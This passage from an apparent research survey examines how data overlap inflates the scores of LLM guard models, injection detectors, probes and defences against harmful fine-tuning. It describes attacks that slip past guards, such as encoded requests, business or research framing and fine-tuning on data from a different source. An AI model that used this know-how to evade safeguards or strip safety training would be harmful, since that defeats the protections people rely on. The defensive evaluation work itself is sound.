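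The estimate also becomes unreliable when few clean prompts remain. *Lost in Inference* (2024) dismisses an apparent gain for this reason. If 950 of 1,000 test prompts overlap and the filter catches 70% of the other 50, the standard error of u is 6.5 points.

### HiveTraceGuard-Pro

Oblakov and colleagues compared their guard model's scores before and after removing overlapping test prompts. The model caught 80.6% of the prompts in the attack part of S-Eval, a safety benchmark. All the overlap they found was in one category, which made up about a tenth of the prompts and used public jailbreak templates that also appeared in the training data. The model caught 99.6% of the prompts in that category and 78.4% of the remaining 9,000.

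The formula gives 0.1 × (99.6 − 78.4), or 2.1 points, which matches the measured drop of 2.2 within rounding. This match confirms only the arithmetic, because removing any group of prompts with those scores would cause the same drop, whether or not the model had trained on them.

Removing the category also took a whole attack method out of the test, as Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge, so the two detection rates describe different mixes of attacks. If the model would have caught 99% of the removed attacks without training on the templates, almost none of the drop is inflation. If it would have caught only 50%, the inflation is about 5 points, which is more than the drop. Testing a version of the model trained without those templates would show how much the score was inflated.

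Their other results show that removing overlapping prompts sometimes barely changes the score. About 21% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, a content-safety benchmark, overlapped with the training data. Removing 199 exact matches changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Removing every prompt with at least half its word sequences in the training data reduced F1 to 0.809, though this too may have changed the difficulty of the test.

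On the Russian prompt-injection set, the model missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks, so removing overlapping prompts could hardly change its 99.9% detection rate. The remaining prompts were not independent of the training data, because Oblakov and colleagues had used the repository they came from as a training source. On the English version, the model caught 88% of attacks. Overlap may not explain the gap, because Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard of the same size, also did better in Russian, catching 89.4% of attacks compared with 73% in English.

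A better guide is a set of 156 Russian requests that Oblakov and colleagues reserved before development and scored once, after freezing the model. The model caught 142 (91%). They had removed training examples that matched this set but did not include the set in their final search for overlap, so some may remain.

### Guard models with unknown training data

A developer who downloads a guard model usually can't search its training data, but the model's documentation sometimes shows overlap with a test set. Oblakov and colleagues flagged an NVIDIA guard's scores on Aegis 2.0 because the guard's training data came partly from Aegis 2.0. Some methods try to infer from a model's outputs whether it has seen a text, but Singh and colleagues consider them ineffective when used without a search of the training data.

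Another approach is to write new prompts and see whether the score falls. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but says the results can't prove it.

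Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that allows nearly everything gets many more public prompts right. We can estimate detection on harmful prompts alone from Young's totals. The ranges below cover every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
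|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point drop almost disappears, but Qwen3Guard still catches far fewer of the new attacks. It remains unclear whether the new attacks were harder or Qwen3Guard had learned the public ones.

The new attacks were different. Young presented requests as business or research tasks and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles he expected to work. One of his examples is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a guard could reasonably allow. Across all the guards, the error rate on the 28 business prompts was 96.8%. Ten guards from different developers are unlikely to have failed so consistently only because they had memorized public prompts.

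### Memorization or the wrong task

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on their own set of 50 prompts generated by a language model, but 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They interpret this as evidence that the detector had memorized public attacks and couldn't recognize new ones.

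A simpler explanation is that the two datasets test different tasks. The detector was built to recognize prompt injection, and the 50 prompts included injections. JailbreakBench's requests are plain questions and commands that don't try to override a model's instructions. The detector caught none of the harmful requests and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, as one would expect from a detector built for a different task. Oblakov and colleagues saw a similar failure when they ran guards on a broad collection of safety benchmarks. One injection-focused detector missed 98.9% of harmful examples.

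Neves and colleagues also describe the JailbreakBench prompts as unseen by every model they compared. Almost half the behaviours came from older datasets, so they would need to check each model's training data to confirm this.

The clearest way to separate these explanations is to train the same model with and without the overlapping examples, changing nothing else. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes nearly this experiment. One version of a model trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six reasoning benchmarks. The second version averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.47% for the first. Both scores come from the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap.

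*StepGuard* trained a version of its guard on filtered data to check whether similar tool descriptions had raised the guard's scores. The retrained version did not do systematically worse. The paper notes that similarity alone could not have shown whether the scores were raised.

Someone who can't retrain the guard can write new prompts that closely match the old ones. For Young's test, this means writing new requests in the plain style of the public prompts and rewriting the public requests as business or research tasks. The table shows roughly what to expect if only one explanation is true.

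| Test prompts | If the guard memorized public prompts | If business and research framing is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Public requests, plain | High detection | High detection |
| New requests, plain | Low | High |
| Public requests, reframed | Low if it memorized the wording, high if it learned the requests | Low |
| New requests, reframed | Low | Low |

For protectai-v2, the equivalent test uses new prompt injections of the same kinds as those in the 50-prompt set. If the detector catches them, memorization can't explain its perfect score, and its failure on JailbreakBench is probably due to the change of task. If it misses them, memorization becomes much more plausible. A developer should run this test before rejecting a detector because of its score on a dataset it was never meant to handle.

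### A threshold chosen on the second benchmark

Neves and colleagues built a detector, GuardNet, and set its threshold at 0.65 on separate data. They report an F1 of 0.714 on JailbreakBench and present it as the result of a blind evaluation. However, they state in a note to their results that this F1 comes from a threshold of 0.80, which scored highest among those they tried on JailbreakBench itself. They don't give the F1 at 0.65, which would measure the detector with its threshold left as originally set.

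At 0.80, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful requests and flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Its F1 is only slightly better than the F1 of a filter that flags everything. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, such a filter has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.667.

This also casts doubt on protectai-v2's score of 0.000 in the same best-F1 ranking. Any detector with an adjustable threshold flags everything when the threshold is low enough, so its best F1 on this dataset can't be below 0.667. Either the search for the best threshold must have left out very low values, or protectai-v2 was scored at a fixed threshold. Its AUC of 0.600 is poor, but it means the detector ranked harmful requests above harmless ones slightly more often than chance. GuardNet's AUC was 0.747, and AUC is a fairer way to compare the two detectors than best F1.

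## How far overlap raises the results of detectors and filters

The clearest way to measure how much overlap raises a score is to test the same defence with and without the shared material. Few experiments on language-model defences do this, so part of the evidence comes from experiments on tables of medical and survey data and on image classifiers.

### Shared rows and labels

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much five common mistakes add to a classifier's AUC. The benchmark has eight tables, six public and two synthetic. Each row is a case, such as a tumour or a voter, and the classifier predicts a yes-or-no label. Sharma trained three simple kinds of classifier on five random splits of each table and paired every run that contained a mistake with a clean run on the same split, which gave 600 pairs across the five mistakes.

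| Mistake | Uses test labels? | Mean rise in AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing each category with the average label of its rows, including test rows | Yes | 2.42 points | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Choosing features by how well they predict the labels, including test labels | Yes | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copying 20% of the test rows into the training data | Yes | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling the features with statistics that include test rows | No | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
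| Filling in missing values with medians that include test rows | No | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

The mistake in the top row, called target encoding, gives the classifier each category's average label as an input, computed with test rows included. If five rows share a category and one is a test row, a fifth of that average comes from the label the classifier is supposed to predict. Sharma used random categories unrelated to the labels, so the whole gain was false. For logistic regression, it was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 points with fifty.

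Copying test rows into the training data raised AUC by only 1.52 points, partly because four fifths of the test rows had no copy there. Accuracy rose by 1.18 points. Accuracy is a simple average over rows, so if the copies changed only the predictions for the copied rows, accuracy on those rows rose by about 5.9 points. The gain also depended on the classifier. Random forests, which can fit small regions around individual rows, gained 2.55 AUC points, while logistic regression, which fits one weight per feature, gained 0.65.

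The increases differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. On a survey about extramarital affairs, where the clean AUC was only 0.703, copying added 3.57 points and target encoding added 9.79. On a dataset of wines, where the clean AUC was already 0.997, neither added more than 0.04. Feature selection added 4.94 points on Fisher's iris data, but for that experiment Sharma had added 150 random features to the four real ones. The clean AUC was 0.991 without the random features, but with them it can't have been much above 0.95, because AUC can't exceed 1.

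The distinction between labelled and unlabelled test data probably carries over to language-model defences. A developer who chooses which layer to probe by comparing accuracy on the test prompts is selecting features with test labels. Subtracting the average activation over all prompts, including test prompts, is closer to scaling and is probably a smaller mistake.

The sizes of the increases Sharma measured don't carry over to guard models. A guard model has far more weights than Sharma's classifiers and can memorize prompts more easily. Evertz and colleagues saw F1 rise by about 0.1 when they leaked the same share of test data to language models. Sharma's rows also came from random splits of a single table, which has no equivalent of attack families or sources. The copied rows were exact duplicates, whereas prompt datasets often share reworded prompts.

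Sharma lists threshold tuning among the most concerning mistakes but did not test it. Its effect would not have shown in the main results, which are AUCs and so do not depend on a chosen threshold.

### Shared sources

Fomin's comparison of probes is the best evidence on what happens when calibration and test data come from the same sources but share no rows. It uses 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. In ordinary cross-validation, the training data usually included many prompts from the same dataset as the test prompt, while the leave-one-dataset-out test excluded that dataset from training.

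| Model that the probe reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not the reported 16.5. The discrepancy is too small to matter, though rounding can't explain it. For Llama, the gap in AUC means that harmless prompts outscored attacks in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%.

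For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the held-out datasets. This is a mild case of selecting on the test data, so the leave-one-dataset-out AUCs for those models are probably a little too high and the gaps a little too small.

Six of the datasets have an official test split, so readers can see how much the gap varies. The table gives accuracy for the Llama probes.

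| Dataset | Contents | Other prompts from the dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
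| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of prompts, so the gaps between them are inexact. Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points, so its gap could easily be due to chance.

Fomin then trained a classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time from the activations and 96.6% of the time from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. Recognizing the dataset is often enough to classify the prompt, because eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. For example, every Mosscap prompt is an attack and comes after the same system instructions about keeping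 the password LIGHTHOUSE secret, so a probe could flag them all by recognizing the instructions.

This can't be the whole explanation, since the gap also appears on datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. It averaged 12.5 points of accuracy on five of them. Fomin left out a sixth, BIPIA, because 95.3% of its prompts are attacks. With BIPIA included, the average gap was 41.1 points.

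### Whether the gap is inflation

No prompt was in both the training and test parts of a cross-validation round, and copies explain little of the gap. Fomin reports a 10.5% rate of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. A prompt that occurs in two datasets stays in the training data when only one of them is held out, although Fomin writes that leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates this leak. The copies therefore probably made the probes look slightly better on held-out harmless datasets. This fits his remark that removing duplicates would widen the gap if it changed anything.

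Whether the gap counts as inflation depends on the claim. For new prompts from the same 18 datasets, 0.996 is a fair estimate. For prompts from new sources it is much too high, but the 8.4-point gap combines the effect of shared sources with real differences in difficulty. When Fomin held out Mosscap, the probe's training data lost that dataset's fixed instructions, but also its only examples of password extraction. A real filter would also be worse at recognizing a kind of attack that was missing from its training data.

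A developer could test the two explanations by also training the probe on password-extraction attempts that other people wrote, with different system instructions. If accuracy on Mosscap recovered, the probe had lacked examples of that kind of attack. If it stayed near 79%, the earlier 99.5% was due more to patterns specific to the dataset.

Differences in scale between probes may also have lowered the pooled AUC. It compares every attack with every harmless prompt, but in the leave-one-dataset-out test those scores come from different probes, and a score of 0.3 from one probe need not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The scales probably do differ, because the best threshold for a single held-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

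Leaving out one dataset at a time can still overstate how well a filter will handle a new kind of attack, because the probe can learn from related datasets. A probe tested on HarmBench, for example, could still learn from AdvBench. When Fomin held out both together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The results also depend on the model that the probe reads. After training without InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in that dataset with Llama-3.1-8B but none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

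Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes rely less on the dataset, and none came close to closing the gap:

| Change to the probe | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Training it against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Giving small datasets more weight, in two versions | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Giving each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
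| Removing 22 suspect features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. Removing the directions that identify datasets changed it more, so those directions must also help to identify attacks. Removing them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of injections in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, and better ones may exist. For now, developers who want to know how a filter will do on new sources have to test it on some.

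### Tuning on the kind of outlier in the test

The comparison is cleaner with image classifiers, because researchers can easily swap the datasets they use for tuning and testing. In the three-dataset test by Shafaei and colleagues, described earlier, a classifier's accuracy dropped by about 30 points when the outliers came from a new dataset.

Harder test images don't explain the drop. Each dataset served in each role, and the classifier could separate nearly every one from the normal images after training on it. But this was an extreme case, because training could adjust every weight in a large network to fit one kind of outlier. The experiments also date from 2018.

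Many outlier detectors add only a few adjustable settings to a trained image classifier. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied five of them in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. KNN measures how far an image's activations are from those of stored images, and its only setting is how many neighbours to count. ReAct caps large activations at an adjustable level, and ASH removes an adjustable share of small ones. VRA and PLF reshape the activations, using three and seven settings respectively.

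When Mondal and colleagues tuned detectors on different sets of outliers, the error rates changed enough that the detectors' ranking sometimes changed too. If a paper tunes detectors on only one set, the detector that performs best may therefore not be the best after tuning on another.

Mondal and colleagues' results also allow a rough estimate of how much a shared source raises a detector's results. OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, tunes detectors for ImageNet classifiers on images from the OpenImage-O collection. It then tests them on two groups of outliers, and only the "far" group includes OpenImage-O. Mondal and colleagues compared this tuning with their own method, which needs no outlier dataset. They trained copies of the classifier without some of the image classes and tuned the detector to detect images from those classes. The table gives the AUC with OpenOOD's tuning minus the AUC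 with theirs, for one classifier trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | Settings | Far group, which includes the tuning source | Near group, which does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLF | 7 | +3.4 points | −1.3 |
| VRA | 3 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| ReAct | 1 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| ASH | 1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| KNN | 1 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

All five detectors benefited more from OpenOOD's tuning in the group that shares a source with the tuning images, and the detectors with more settings gained most there. A second classifier, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, showed the same difference between the groups. But the estimate is suggestive at best. The pattern was weak and inconsistent for two classifiers trained on CIFAR, a collection of small images. OpenImage-O is also only one of three datasets in the far group, and tuning on it may help with the other two because they are similar to it.

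The number of settings a detector has does not reliably predict how much its results depend on the tuning data. On CIFAR-10, tuning on random noise instead of missing classes lowered VRA's average AUC over six sets of outliers from 0.898 to 0.745. PLF has more than twice as many settings, but its average fell only from 0.893 to 0.860. KNN has only one setting, yet on ImageNet-1K its AUC on photographs from iNaturalist was 0.638 after tuning on noise and 0.864 after tuning on images altered to fool the classifier. That setting can affect AUC because, unlike a threshold, it changes the order of the scores.

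### Giving a defence the request behind the attack

Information from the test set can also reach a defence during the test, even if the two share no calibration data. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied attacks that encode a harmful request, for example as a piece of code to complete. Some defences have an internal step that reads the user's request. A deployed defence can pass only the encoded prompt to that step, but an evaluator also has the original request and may pass that instead.

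The most extreme case involved ECSO, a defence for models that accept images. The model checks its own answer and, if the answer seems harmful, writes a caption for the image and answers again from the caption. ECSO does nothing unless the prompt includes an image, so Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated picture to each attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO appeared to reduce the attack success rate by 63 points, from 68% to 5%, when its internal steps received the original request. When they received the encoded prompt, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

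Zhang and colleagues had collected the two sets of results on different days, and hosted models can change between runs. They therefore repeated four of their seven combinations of model and attack, testing both versions in one campaign. The original request still added 23 to 49 points to ECSO's apparent benefit, compared with 33 to 60 before. Changes in the models may explain part of the first result, but not most of it.

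A larger experiment tested three defences on two open models with two encodings, all on one day. Each combination had 100 prompts. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 39% to 60% of the time.

| Defence | Attack success, given the encoded prompt | Attack success, given the original request | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a guard model that blocks harmful prompts | 25% to 48% | 1% | 24 to 47 points |
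| ECSO | 43% to 52% | 12% to 35% | 12 to 36 |
| SemanticSmooth, which rewords the prompt several ways and votes among the answers | 2% to 47% | 3% to 49% | −3 to −1 |

WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points when given the encoded prompts, but appeared to lower it by 38 to 59 points when given the original request. SemanticSmooth's results barely changed, because it used the original request only in the vote, after the model had already answered reworded versions of the encoded prompt.

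Zhang and colleagues gave the original request to one of ECSO's internal steps at a time to see which ones inflated its results. Giving it to the step that writes the new answer lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two combinations where the total effect was large. The model then received the plain harmful request at that step instead of the encoded attack, so the test no longer measured a defence against encoded attacks. They found no significant effect from giving the request to the harm check, which they had expected to account for most of the inflation because it decides whether the first answer stands.

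This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues inspected the code of four other testing tools and one benchmark, and found that the benchmark stores the original request and the attacker's text side by side without marking which is which. They found no published result inflated this way, so nobody knows how common the mistake is.

### Comparing the sizes

The table puts the results together. They use different measures, so only large differences between rows mean anything.

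| Study | What the system shared with the test | Parts it could affect | Rise in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Rows without labels | Feature scales, filled-in values | About 0 AUC points |
| Sharma | Labels, or 20% of rows with labels | From one feature to every weight | 1.5 to 2.4 AUC points |
| Mondal and colleagues | One source of outliers | 1 to 7 settings | 0.3 to 3.4 AUC points |
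| Fomin | Datasets | Every weight of a probe | 8.0 to 16.5 AUC points |
| Shafaei and colleagues | The set of outliers | Every weight of an image classifier | About 30 points of accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | The original request | The text that internal steps read | −3 to 47 points of attack success |

The largest effects of calibration data come from systems that fitted all their weights to it. But KNN's results show that the number of fitted parts doesn't alone determine the effect, and the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested fitted nothing to the test data. It matters more whether the shared information can change decisions on the test examples. A guard model that reads the plain request can block nearly every example, but a vote among finished answers can make little use of the request.

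Test labels show which changes to a defence will improve its score. Without them, adjusting the defence to the test data is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it, which may be why the effects of Sharma's two mistakes with unlabelled data averaged out near zero. In Fomin's cross-validation, the probe received no test labels directly, but the dataset often indicated what they were.

The amount of overlap also differs more than the table suggests. Only a fifth of Sharma's test rows had copies in the training data, whereas almost every test prompt in Fomin's cross-validation came from a dataset the probe had trained on. This helps explain how shared datasets could raise results more than exact copies did, although the studies also used different classifiers and data.

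Overlap can't improve a result beyond the best possible score, so even extensive overlap may add little. If a detector's AUC is 0.99 without overlap, complete memorization can add only 0.01. Attack success rates can't fall below zero. When WildGuard received the original request, attack success was 1% in all four combinations, so the inflation was nearly as large as it could be. The inflation ranged from 24 to 47 points mainly because the attacks succeeded at different rates against WildGuard in the fair test.

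These results don't give a developer a correction to subtract from her own score. If she trained her filter on the same sources as its test set, Fomin's results suggest its AUC on new sources could easily be 10 points lower, but the drop on any single source could be close to zero or much more than 10 points.

### A threshold set on the test attacks

Little of this evidence isolates the effect of using the test attacks to choose a language-model defence's threshold, although that is the simplest form of the problem. Some experiments measured AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, and the others changed weights, settings that alter the scores, or the text that the defence received.

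A result in an appendix to Fomin's paper comes closest to measuring this effect. He looked for the threshold that gave the Llama probes the highest F1 on the same held-out predictions used to score them. The best threshold, 0.01, gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5. The weights and prompts were the same, so only the threshold can explain the 5.5-point difference.

But part of that difference is the ordinary benefit of calibration, since nobody had set the default threshold on separate data, so the difference doesn't measure inflation. A single threshold can hardly fit chance patterns in over 100,000 labelled prompts, and 0.01 would probably do about as well on new prompts from the same datasets. It might not do as well on prompts from new sources, given how much the best threshold varied.

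A threshold that flags almost everything can also have a high F1. On BIPIA, F1 was 17 points lower at the default threshold than at 0.01, the best threshold. But 95.3% of BIPIA's prompts are attacks, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.976. The 17-point gain from using the best threshold may therefore have come with many false alarms.

Biswas's results suggest that tuning the threshold would make little difference for some detectors without increasing false alarms. The attacks that his three detectors missed had an average score of about 0.01 or less in every dataset where he could measure it. Moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would catch few of them. To catch most, a developer would have to set the threshold close to zero, where many harmless prompts also score. For MTK and the SAA attack, by contrast, a slightly looser threshold made nearly all the difference.

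A paired experiment could measure the effect directly. Suppose a researcher has a finished detector, twelve attack families with 200 prompts each, and 2,000 harmless prompts. She randomly splits each family's attacks, and the harmless prompts, into equal halves for calibration and testing. She then sets the threshold on four different sets of data, always by the same rule, such as maximising the detection rate minus the false positive rate, and scores all four versions on the same test halves.

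| Attacks used to set the threshold | Harmless prompts used | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the other eleven families | Calibration half | (starting point) |
| The family's calibration half | Calibration half | The benefit of knowing the family |
| The family's test half | Calibration half | Inflation from sharing attacks |
| The family's test half | Test half | Further inflation from sharing harmless prompts |

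The detector, test prompts, rule and number of calibration prompts are the same throughout, so differences in difficulty can't explain a change in the score. The researcher should repeat the random splits many times and report the detection rate and false positive rate separately, since a looser threshold raises both. To estimate the uncertainty, she should resample whole families, as Qian and colleagues did with attack methods.

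The rule for setting the threshold has to use the attacks, because a rule that only fixes the false positive rate on harmless prompts will give identical thresholds in the first three rows. If the rule requires a detection rate of 95%, using the same attacks for calibration and testing will guarantee that rate on the test, and a poor threshold will mainly affect the false positive rate.

The experiment takes little compute, since the researcher needs to run the detector only once on each prompt and can then try every threshold on the stored scores. The detection rates at two thresholds differ by the share of test attacks that score between them. If 3 of 100 test attacks score between the clean threshold and the one set on the test half, the detection rates differ by 3 percentage points.

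Measuring the effect of overlap on trained weights or stored prompts requires refitting the detector. Test attacks should replace calibration attacks rather than be added to them, so that the amount of data stays the same. The copies Sharma added enlarged the training set by about 7%, which may have contributed slightly to the gain.

Tehabsim and colleagues' experiment with MTK's stored prompts, described earlier, is a good example to follow. They replaced prompts at fixed positions and kept the total number constant. They explain that rerunning MTK with a new random seed would not have been enough, because the seed determines the stored prompts, the sample of test attacks and part of the detector's fitting, and any of these could change the result. The experiment measured the effect of familiarity with an attack family. Repeating it with the test prompts themselves as replacements would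 show how much exact overlap adds to that effect.

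## Defences against harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who can download a model's weights, or pay for a service that retrains it, can undo its safety training by fine-tuning it on harmful questions with compliant answers. Some developers try to prevent this by training the model beforehand so that it learns little from such data. Both the defence and the attack therefore use harmful data, and in published tests both often draw it from one public collection, such as BeaverTails. If the samples are identical, the defender has prepared the model for the exact attack it will face, which a real defender can rarely do.

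### Three datasets and a judge

Testing a defence against harmful fine-tuning takes three sets of examples. The defender trains the model on the defence samples, and the attacker trains it on the attack samples. An evaluator then asks the attacked model the third set, which consists of harmful test questions, and measures how harmful its answers are. Any two of these sets can overlap.

| Sets that overlap | Likely effect on the harmfulness measured after the attack |
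|---|---|
| Defence samples and attack samples | Too low, because the defender prepared for those samples |
| Defence samples and test questions | Too low, because the model may have practised refusing those questions |
| Attack samples and test questions | Too high, because the attack taught the model to answer those questions |

The overlap in the last row also raises the score of the undefended model used for comparison, so it can exaggerate the defence's advantage.

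The judge that scores the answers can share data with all three sets. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained their judge on about 330,000 question-answer pairs, nearly the whole BeaverTails dataset. They also used the judge to select safe answers for the defence samples. To check the judge, they had GPT-4 rate some of the answers for harmfulness on a five-point scale. After an attack, the undefended model averaged 4.27 and the defended one 1.81, so the defence's advantage doesn't depend on the shared judge.

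### Why the choice of samples matters

BECON, the defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, shows how a defence can depend on its samples. Let L_D be the model's average loss on the defence samples, which is lower the better it predicts the harmful answers. If an attacker moves the weights θ a small distance ρ in the direction that reduces this loss fastest, the loss falls by about

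ρ‖∇L_D(θ)‖,

where ∇L_D is the gradient of the loss. BECON trains the model to keep this quantity small, so that harmful training starts on a plateau where each step achieves little. It also changes the curvature of the loss to slow down later steps.

The attacker, however, reduces the loss on his own samples, L_A. The triangle inequality gives

‖∇L_A‖ ≤ ‖∇L_D‖ + ‖∇L_A − ∇L_D‖.

BECON directly limits only the first term on the right. The second term is zero if the attacker uses the defence samples, and may be small if he uses others from the same collection. If his samples come from somewhere else, it could be large. The defence may still work then, because different harmful datasets have a lot in common, but only a test with other data can show whether it does.

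### The generalization condition

*Representation Noising* takes its criteria from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets four conditions for a defence. The model must resist harmful training and keep its performance on harmless tasks, and the defence must generalize. Optionally, the model should also remain trainable on harmless data.

A defence is strongly resistant if no amount of harmful training pushes the model past a chosen level of harmfulness. It is weakly resistant if pushing the model past that level takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows.

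A defence generalizes if it is built only on D, one subset of the harmful data, and still resists an attack that uses D′, another subset that shares no samples with D. The generalization is in-domain if both subsets come from the same domain, such as toxic text. It is cross-domain if they come from different ones, as when the defender trains on toxic text and the attacker on harmful questions and answers.

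Keeping calibration data apart from attack data matters because a defender is very unlikely to have the attacker's samples. The attacker chooses them after the model's release and has no reason to disclose them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore recommends testing a defence first with attack samples that were not used to build it, and then with a whole BeaverTails category, such as animal abuse, that was left out of the defence.

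### RepNoise on unseen samples and categories

Rosati and colleagues followed this advice with RepNoise, an early defence for models whose weights are public. RepNoise trains a model to keep its harmless answers and to make harmful ones less likely. It also pushes the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise, which is meant to remove the information an attacker would use.

The RepNoise paper's main tests used the same samples for defence and attack, which the paper describes as the best case for the defender. In a further test, RepNoise was trained on 5,000 random BeaverTails samples and attacked with 5,000 others. Five categories of harm were also withheld from the defence, and the model was attacked with 1,000 samples from each.

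The table shows the harmfulness of Llama-2-7B-chat on a scale from 0 to 1. The weak and strong attacks use the lowest and highest of three learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights.

| Attack samples | Undefended, weak attack | RepNoise, weak attack | Undefended, strong attack | RepNoise, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the defence samples (1,000) | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
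| Unseen half (5,000) | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Crime, withheld | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Privacy, withheld | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Toxic content, withheld | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Violence, withheld | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit, withheld | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

RepNoise did about as well against unseen samples as against the samples used for the defence, so sharing samples between defence and attack seems to have added almost nothing to its result. Withholding categories also made little difference. The scores near zero for sexually explicit content need checking. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues found that some attacked models scored 0.00 only because they no longer wrote fluent text.

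Random variation could still hide a small inflation. With the weak attack, the undefended model scored lower after training on 5,000 samples than on 1,000, although more harmful data should raise the score. Rosati and colleagues also used a single random seed unless they stated otherwise. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* later tested RepNoise with three seeds in a different setup, and the share of harmful answers after the same attack was 9.6%, 46.2% and 42.2%. If results vary that much, single runs can't reveal a difference of a few points between shared and separate samples.

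RepNoise also falls slightly short of a strict standard. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests that an attacked model should be no more harmful than the original model was before the attack. The original model had a harmfulness score of 0.05, while RepNoise scored 0.08 to 0.13 even when the attacker used the defence samples.

### What a withheld category still shares

Rosati and colleagues point out that their withheld categories are still in-distribution, because they come from the same collection as the defence samples. The questions in BeaverTails are based on prompts from one earlier red-teaming project, and a single language model, Alpaca-7B, generated the harmful answers. An attack with the crime samples therefore uses a new topic, but its answers come from the same model and probably have much the same style.

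The categories also overlap, since a BeaverTails answer can have several labels. A developer who withholds the violence category has to remove every sample with that label, including those also labelled as crime.

Withheld data can also influence a defence through the choice of settings. RepNoise has a learning rate, a number of passes through the data, and two weights that balance its training aims. Rosati and colleagues searched a grid of up to 630 combinations of these settings. A developer has to choose among them without using the withheld categories, as with any choice among versions of a defence.

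RepNoise did well on five withheld categories but much worse when the attack data came from a different dataset. A defence built on BeaverTails could fail against an attack with samples from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions. RepNoise also gave no protection against fine-tuning on toxic text when the defence samples were harmful questions and answers. The HEx-PHI failure is more worrying because HEx-PHI contains the same kind of material as BeaverTails.

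### BECON and a second source

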